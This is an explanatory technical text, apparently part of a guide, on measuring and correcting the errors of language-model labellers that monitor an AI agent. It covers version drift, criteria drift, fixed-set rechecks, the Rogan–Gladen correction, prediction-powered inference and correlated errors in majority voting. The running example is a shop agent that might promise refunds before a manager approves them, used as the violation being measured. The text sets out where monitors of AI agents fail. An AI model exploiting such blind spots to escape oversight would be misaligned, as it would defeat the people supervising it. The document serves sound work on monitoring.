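A project described in *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions every day and every month and found smaller changes, most of them below 5% according to Chen and colleagues.

More recent models still change in unpredictable ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), successive versions of three openly available models scored the same machine learning research proposals. The table shows the change in the average score, in standard deviations (SD), and how much of the top 30% changed. The last column subtracts the average turnover between repeated runs of the same version.

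| Version change | Average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Beyond repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average hardly changed, but the new version ranked the proposals very differently. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score, so any threshold would have marked almost all of them true or almost all false. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the problem did not occur when the model reviewed code. A prompt that works with one version may therefore fail with the next. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap, so adding context to the prompt is unlikely to restore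 the old labels.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five changes of model version on 977 Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. All five shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. If a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average score would fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well. Averaging the scores from repeated calls made them more stable but not more accurate.

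Both studies measured scores, so they don't show what share of true-or-false labels would change, which depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. They do show that a developer can't predict which way scores will shift just from knowing that a model is newer. Updates don't reliably improve labelling either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested models on four datasets and found a robust gain between neighbouring models only when Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Successive releases of MiniMax brought no such gain.

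Editing the prompt can change scores more than replacing the model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a model to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The overall score for summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 26% of the scores stayed the same. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash with the original prompt changed the average by 0.05.

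### When the outputs change

A labeller can also become less accurate without changing, if the outputs it labels change. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems and submitted its answers to a website that tests code automatically. The site accepted 26 answers (52%) from the March version and 5 (10%) from the June version. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the site couldn't run. After the researchers removed this extra text, 35 of the June answers passed, compared with 26 of the March answers, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems even though its measured success rate had fallen.

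With the cleaned-up answers as the reference, the site's sensitivity for "this code solves the problem" fell from 100% to 14%. A rule that inspects tool calls could fail in the same way if a new agent model wrote order numbers in a different format.

Learned labellers have a similar problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) examines judges trained on the responses of current models. Most had difficulty with responses from newer models but relatively little trouble with responses from older ones. All the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, so a shop's labeller may become less accurate when customers start asking about a new product. Classifiers make similar errors on unfamiliar data in a single test, but here the data become unfamiliar after the labeller has gone into use.

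A change in the model's style is one likely reason that a label's meaning changes over time. In March 2023, GPT-4 explained its refusals in a whole paragraph, but by June it often wrote only that it was sorry and couldn't assist. A classifier for *refused* that had learned to recognise the explanations might miss the shorter refusals.

The organisation that runs the monitor may have no control over when the agent changes. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that military planning staffs buy models as finished components, which the vendor updates on its own schedule.

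### When the criteria change

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine professionals developing automatic checks for a language model's outputs (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). In the standard task, the model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

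Two participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues began with the criterion that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs fell slightly short, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they came across new types of bad output. The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, and they work them out through the grading itself.

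Suppose an output lists four proper nouns and one common noun. The proposition "the entities are proper nouns" is false under the first criterion and true under the second. A labeller that still applies the first would now seem to have missed a case, although neither it nor the output has changed.

Criteria drift isn't necessarily a mistake. Shankar and colleagues compare it to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after reading some of the papers, then regrade the earlier ones. Forcing people to stick to their first criteria can be worse. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. But a monitor's chart may combine labels from before and after the change as if they meant the same thing.

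The study followed nine people for one session each, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how much it affects a monitor over months of use. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw. If criteria depend on outputs in this way, giving the agent a new model can change both.

### Pinning the versions

The simplest safeguard is to pin the labeller, which means using an exact model version instead of a name like "latest" that the vendor can point at a different model. The team running the monitor should also fix the prompt, the sampling settings, the threshold and the code that reads the model's answer, and store a version number for this configuration with every label. If the reported violation rate jumps on the day the configuration changed, the team will then know to check whether the change caused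 it.

Pinning works best for a model that the shop runs itself, because the shop can verify that the model's files are unchanged. With a hosted model, the shop has to trust the vendor not to change it. The vendor can also withdraw the pinned version, as happened during Sunkavalli's study, when Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English tests.

Keeping the same pinned labeller for years reduces drift from changes to the labeller, but it increases exposure to drift from changes in the agent's outputs, because judges tend to do better on older models' responses than on newer ones. The shop therefore needs a safe way to replace the labeller.

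### Relabelling a fixed set of examples

A fixed set contains conversations with reference labels from people. Whenever the shop wants to change the labeller, it can follow these steps:

1. Run the current version on the set twice, to find out how many labels change by chance.
2. Run the new version on the same set.
3. Compare the labels one by one, since new errors can cancel out corrected ones in the overall accuracy.
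4. Pass both sets of labels through the monitor and count the verdicts that change.

The set should contain a much higher proportion of violations than ordinary traffic. At a violation rate of 5%, 200 random conversations contain about 10 violations. If an update gives the labeller a new 15% chance of missing each one, there is a 20% chance that none of the 10 labels change. With 100 violations, about 15 labels would change. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100 essays. True-or-false labels carry less information than scores, so they probably require a larger set.

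Zhang and Yang recommend that developers not use the new version if most of its scores have collapsed to a single value. If the order of the cases has changed more than it does between repeated runs, they recommend either rescoring the old cases or keeping the old version. If all the scores have only shifted up or down, they consider recalibration enough.

A fixed set is better at detecting a change than at measuring its size. Gemma 4 was 0.30 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's fixed set, but only 0.11 SD stricter on the larger pool. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD on the fixed set and 0.73 SD on the pool.

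Relabelling before each planned change doesn't catch an update that the vendor doesn't announce. Li therefore mixes rechecks into normal operation. After every five new items, the labeller scores one of 200 fixed examples again. For each quality criterion, the method keeps a running total that starts at 1, and each recheck multiplies it by

1 + λ × (q₀ − g)

Here g is the gap between the model's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q₀ is the average gap at the start. The factor λ depends only on earlier rechecks. If the model becomes stricter, g tends to fall below q₀ and the total grows. A second total, with the sign reversed, grows if the model becomes more lenient.

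As long as the labeller hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that any given total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria and two directions make ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test doesn't keep this limit on false alarms if someone repeats it after every recheck. It raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs in which the labeller hadn't changed.

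Li's method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 new items. With only 50 examples and a recheck every 20 items, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

The method also tests separately for a decline in the product. If both tests raise an alarm, it attributes the decline to the labeller unless the alarm from the fixed set comes much later. With the stricter prompt, this attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also declined, but the method deliberately reports only the labeller's change, because a changed labeller can't provide reliable evidence about the product. The shop would have to test the agent again after repairing the labeller.

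The fixed set shows labeller changes clearly because changes in the agent's outputs can't affect it. For the same reason, it can't reveal new kinds of output. If Chen and colleagues had resubmitted the March answers in June, the website would have accepted the same 26, and the test would have seemed to work perfectly. The set's reference labels also reflect the criteria people used when they created the set, and Li notes that it needs refreshing if the human standard changes.

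### Sampling current conversations

To detect new kinds of output, the shop has to have people label a fresh random sample of conversations without first seeing the labeller's answers. The sample must include unflagged conversations, because those contain the missed violations. In the earlier example, the less sensitive labeller leaves 100 violations among 9,600 unflagged conversations, or 1 in 96, compared with 1 in 381 before the update. A reviewer who reads 200 unflagged conversations would find about two violations now and would probably have found none before, so small monthly samples reveal the drop in sensitivity only slowly. A larger sample makes sense right after the agent gets a new model or tool.

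A fresh sample shows errors caused by changes in the labeller as well as errors caused by new outputs, but it doesn't distinguish between them. If the reviewers' criteria have changed, their disagreements with the labeller will look like labeller errors.

### Dating the definition

The shop should write down what each proposition means and date every revision. For *agreed*, the customer's consent to a cancellation, the record might contain two entries:

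- **3 March:** True if the customer accepts the agent's offer to cancel the order.
- **16 June:** A hesitant answer such as "That's probably best" no longer counts. The agent must ask again.

After the second entry, the monitor will report more violations even if the agent behaves as before. To keep the figures comparable, people can relabel the fixed set and a sample of earlier conversations under the new definition. The shop can then report June's violation rate under both definitions and mark on its chart where the definition changed.

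A written definition records only the changes that people notice. To detect the others, the shop can add old examples to the reviewers' queue without marking them as old. If Ana labelled a hesitant answer as agreement in March but not in September, her criteria may have changed. Some of her labels would differ by chance, so the shop also needs to know how often she labels the same example differently within a few days.

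### Finding the source of a change

The safeguards cover different sources of drift:

| Safeguard | Labeller changes | Outputs change | Criteria change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Prevents most changes | No protection | No protection |
| Fixed set, relabelled by the labeller | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Fresh sample, labelled by people | Detects | Detects | Can mistake for labeller errors |
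| Old examples, relabelled by people | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Dated definition | Misses | Misses | Records known revisions |

Suppose the reported violation rate falls from 4.75% to 4%. To find out why, the shop should first test the labeller on the fixed set, which takes the least work because the reference labels already exist. If the labeller now misses violations that it used to detect, the shop can go back to the old version or adjust the new one.

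If the labels on the fixed set are the same as before, people should label a fresh sample mixed with some old examples that aren't marked as old. If the labeller misses more violations in the fresh sample, but people label the old examples as they did before, this suggests that the agent's outputs have changed. The shop can then add the new kinds of output to its tests, but should keep the original fixed set separate so that later results are comparable. If people also label the old examples differently, they need to agree on a definition before anyone can judge the labeller. The shop has good reason to believe that the agent has improved only if none of these checks finds a change.

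## Measuring a labeller's errors and correcting for them

Fixed sets and fresh samples both need people to label steps by hand, and a team can label only a small share of its steps this way. It therefore has to choose those steps carefully and work out how much it can infer from them about the rest.

Suppose the shop's agent must not promise a refund before a manager approves it. In May, the agent had 10,000 conversations of ten steps each, and a prompted language model labelled 8,000 of the 100,000 steps *promise*.

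### Which steps to check

In a simple random sample of 1,000 steps, only about 80 would carry the label *promise*, so the shop draws 1 in 20 of the marked steps and 1 in 100 of the others. The reviewers don't see the labeller's answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of a language-model judge, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it.

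| | Marked *promise* | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in May | 8,000 | 92,000 |
| Steps checked | 400 | 920 |
| True, according to reviewers | 260 | 13 |
| False, according to reviewers | 140 | 907 |

Each checked step in the first column represents 20 steps, and each in the second represents 100. The shop therefore estimates that the labeller detected 5,200 promises, missed 1,300, and wrongly marked 2,800 of the 93,500 steps without a promise. Its sensitivity is 5,200 / 6,500, or 80%, and its specificity is 90,700 / 93,500, or 97%. Without the weights, sensitivity would appear to be 260 / 273, or 95%.

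If the shop had checked only marked steps, it would have learned that 65% of the marks were correct, but not how many promises the labeller had missed, because every missed promise is in an unmarked step.

Even with the better design, the sensitivity estimate depends on 13 steps. The 95% interval for that count runs from about 7 to 22, so sensitivity could be from 70% to 88%. Reviewers would have to check roughly four times as many unmarked steps to halve this range.

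Each proposition needs its own table, and rare ones need extra draws. If the labeller marks "the reply contains another customer's address" at only 40 steps, reviewers should check all 40. To find missed cases, the shop can draw more heavily from unmarked replies that contain a postcode, then give those draws a lower weight. It must also keep drawing from the other unmarked replies, or it will never find missed addresses that have no postcode.

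### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers collect 300 true cases at random and the labeller has marked all of them. If its miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^300. That chance falls to 5% at

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a labeller misses nothing in a sample of 300 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n cases with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

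Promises occur at 6.5% of steps, so reviewers would need to check about 4,600 random steps to find 300 true cases. For a proposition that is true at 1 step in 1,000, they would need to check about 300,000. Writing 300 examples would be quicker, but those examples would have the same gaps as generated training data.

Even if reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of 300 unmarked steps, up to 1% of all unmarked steps could still be missed cases. If a labeller marks 40 of 100,000 steps as disclosing an address and reviewers confirm 30 of them, about 1,000 of the other 99,960 steps could still be missed disclosures, so the labeller's sensitivity could be as low as about 3%.

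### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In June, the labeller marks *promise* at 6% of steps. These marks include true cases that it detects and false cases that it marks by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore

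true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. With May's error rates, June's true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 3.9%. As a check, suppose the proposition is true of 39 steps out of 1,000. The labeller marks 31 of those and 29 of the other 961, for a total of 60, which matches the 6% in the formula.

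*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate overstates low true rates and understates high ones. For this labeller, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 13%.

The correction breaks down when a proposition is rare and its specificity uncertain. A labeller with a specificity of 97% marks 3% of steps even if the proposition is never true. Suppose it marks 3.1%, with a sensitivity of 80%:

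| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 96.5% | −0.5% |
| 97.0% | 0.1% |
| 97.5% | 0.8% |

A thousand hand-checked false cases can't settle which row applies, because they determine specificity only to within about one percentage point either way.

A medical example shows how much a corrected rate can depend on a single error in the validation data. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%). In an earlier validation study, the test had given a false positive for 1 of 32 women without HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the corrected rate would have been about 5.7%, and with a second one it would have been below zero.

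Collecting more machine labels doesn't reduce uncertainty about the labeller's error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, discuss a Spanish Covid-19 survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive. The test's specificity was between 96.5% and 100%. At its estimated sensitivity of 82.1%, the corrected rate is 1.9% if the specificity was 96.5% and 6.1% if it was 100%.

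The interval around a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty about the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a language model that judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The study generated 10,000 variants of its data, redrawing the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected rates. It redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related, and the shop should redraw whole conversations for the same reason. The study also replaced negative estimates with zero, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that there were no cases.

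### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of June's steps, and the shop subtracts the average difference between the machine's labels and theirs:

estimate = machine rate on all steps − (machine rate − human rate) on checked steps

Suppose the labeller marks 6.0% of all steps in June. In a random sample of 1,000 of those steps, it marks 62 and people mark 41, so its rate in the sample is 2.1 percentage points too high. Subtracting this gap from 6.0% gives an estimate of 3.9% for June. This method has no systematic error even if the labeller is poor, because the gap in a random sample equals, on average, the gap in the whole month.

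A poor labeller does make the estimate less precise, however. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore limits the influence of the machine labels with a factor λ:

estimate = human rate on checked steps + λ × (machine rate on all steps − machine rate on checked steps)

At λ = 0, only the human labels count, and λ = 1 gives the basic version. The best value here is about 0.5. Formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these margins for 1,000 random hand-checks and 100,000 machine labels:

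| Method | 95% margin around 3.9% |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.5 points |
| Basic PPI | ±1.2 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±0.9 points |

Without the machine labels, people would have to check about 1,650 steps to match tuned PPI. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the labeller, so there is little reason to use it when you have a fresh random sample.

The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can reuse old hand-checks after the true rate has changed. In May, the labeller marked 8% of steps and the true rate was 6.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. Subtracting that gap from June's 6% would give 4.5%, which is too high because the gap depends on the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 3.9% from the same May data. Lee and colleagues confirm this advantage in simulations. However, the correction requires the labeller's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same,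 and a new agent model could change both.

The shop should also decide in advance how many steps to check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary intervals generally lose their guarantee if people watch the results and stop checking once the estimate looks precise enough, and it develops intervals that allow for early stopping.

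### Tests on language-model judges

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers, estimated its error rates from 10% of the votes, and corrected the win rates it gave on the other 90%. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

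They also compared the corrected estimates from seven judges with a simpler method, estimating the win rate directly from the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, the direct estimate was more precise than the corrected one for every judge, including Claude Opus 4.6. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be better.

Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

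| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate hand-checks | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse and still gave an interval that excluded the truth. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold, compared with 1.3 times for the shop's labeller, where the denominator was 0.77.

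Fiedler recommends reporting this denominator for each model, along with the difference between the models. But a small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On maths questions, the judge's reliability didn't clearly differ between the two models and their accuracy was almost equal, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. To find out whether a new agent promises fewer refunds than the old one, the shop should hand-check steps from both.

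### Why the shop must also check whole runs

These corrections correct the estimated rate but don't change the labels the monitor receives. A rate can be nearly right even when many labels are wrong, because false positives and missed cases offset each other. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* produced 8 false positives and missed 16 cases, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

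A labeller's error rates do not determine how many verdicts are wrong. In May, the labeller had a sensitivity of 80% and missed about 1,300 promises. If the manager had already approved all those refunds, none of the misses would hide a violation. With the same sensitivity, up to about 1,300 runs could contain a missed violation if each promise came before approval and in a different conversation.

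*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows what a full calculation requires. Its simulated car must stop before a crossing if and only if a pedestrian is there. The paper combines the classifier's error rates with a model of the car's controller to get a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, and uses it to calculate the probability that the car obeys its LTL rules. It found that maximising sensitivity, the usual aim in safety-critical systems, isn't always the best way to satisfy the rules. A shop has no comparable model of how customers and its agent behave, so it has to measure verdict errors directly.

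Suppose the monitor reports violations in 400 of 10,000 conversations. Reviewers read 200 of those 400 and 600 of the rest, and judge each one by the English rule so that they also notice mistakes in the formula. They confirm 120 of the 200 reported violations and find 3 violations among the other 600 conversations. This suggests that the monitor caught 240 violations and missed 48. The estimate of 48 is based on only three conversations, so the number missed could be anywhere from about 10 to 140.

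A small sample of runs proves little, even if it contains no errors. If a shop checked 40 randomly chosen runs and found every verdict correct, up to 7% of its runs could still have a wrong verdict.

### Several labellers voting

A shop might try to reduce errors by asking three labellers and taking the majority answer. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

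3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and the extra labellers add nothing. If half of each labeller's errors are shared by all three and the other half are independent, the majority's error rate is about 5.8%. More labellers could remove the independent errors, but the shared errors would remain, in 5% of cases.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

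This measure doesn't carry over directly to true-or-false labels, because two labellers that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. The relevant measure for such labels is how often the labellers err on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three labellers were each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors were as strongly correlated, their majority vote would still be wrong in at least 7.9% of cases.

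Voting can also do worse than the best labeller alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. One reason is that the models shared errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

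Before relying on a vote, the shop should count how often its labellers err together on the hand-checked steps. An inspection rule and a language model may complement each other better than two language models. For *approved*, a rule can read the manager's entry in the refund system while a model reads the chat. Reviewers can also use disagreements to choose which steps to check, but they need to include some steps on which all the labellers agree, because errors shared by all of them occur only there.

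For the same reason, a second language model can't replace people as the source of reference labels. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Weak supervision combines unreliable labellers without any reference labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) used it to produce training data for classifiers. In Snorkel, a "labelling function" is a rough heuristic that a user writes, such as "vote for *promise* if the reply contains the words *refund* and *will*". Snorkel estimates how reliable each heuristic is, combines their votes into training labels, and trains a classifier on them. For a monitor, the labelling function would be the finished classifier rather than these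 heuristics.

A simplified case with three labellers shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If two labellers have accuracies a and b and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is equivalent to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose labellers A and B agree on 74% of steps, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two equations that contain A and dividing by the third gives

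(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, although nobody has checked a single label.

The calculation assumes that the labellers do better than guessing, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. It also assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on true and false cases, which is a serious problem for rare propositions. Three labellers that never mark an address disclosure agree on every step, so the method would rate them as perfect even though their sensitivity is zero.

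Independence matters just as much. Suppose C is a copy of B, which is 80% accurate. A still agrees with each of them on 74% of steps, but B and C now agree on every step. The calculation therefore estimates the accuracy of B and C at 100% and that of A at only 74%, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

Snorkel can allow for some dependence between heuristics, and it worked well for its original purpose. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times as fast with it as by hand-labelling, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those from seven hours of hand-labelling. An audit is harder because it requires estimating how often the labellers are wrong about the same output. If two language models both wrongly label "I'll see what I can do about a refund" as a promise, their agreement looks the same as if they were right, and only a reference label can reveal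 the error.
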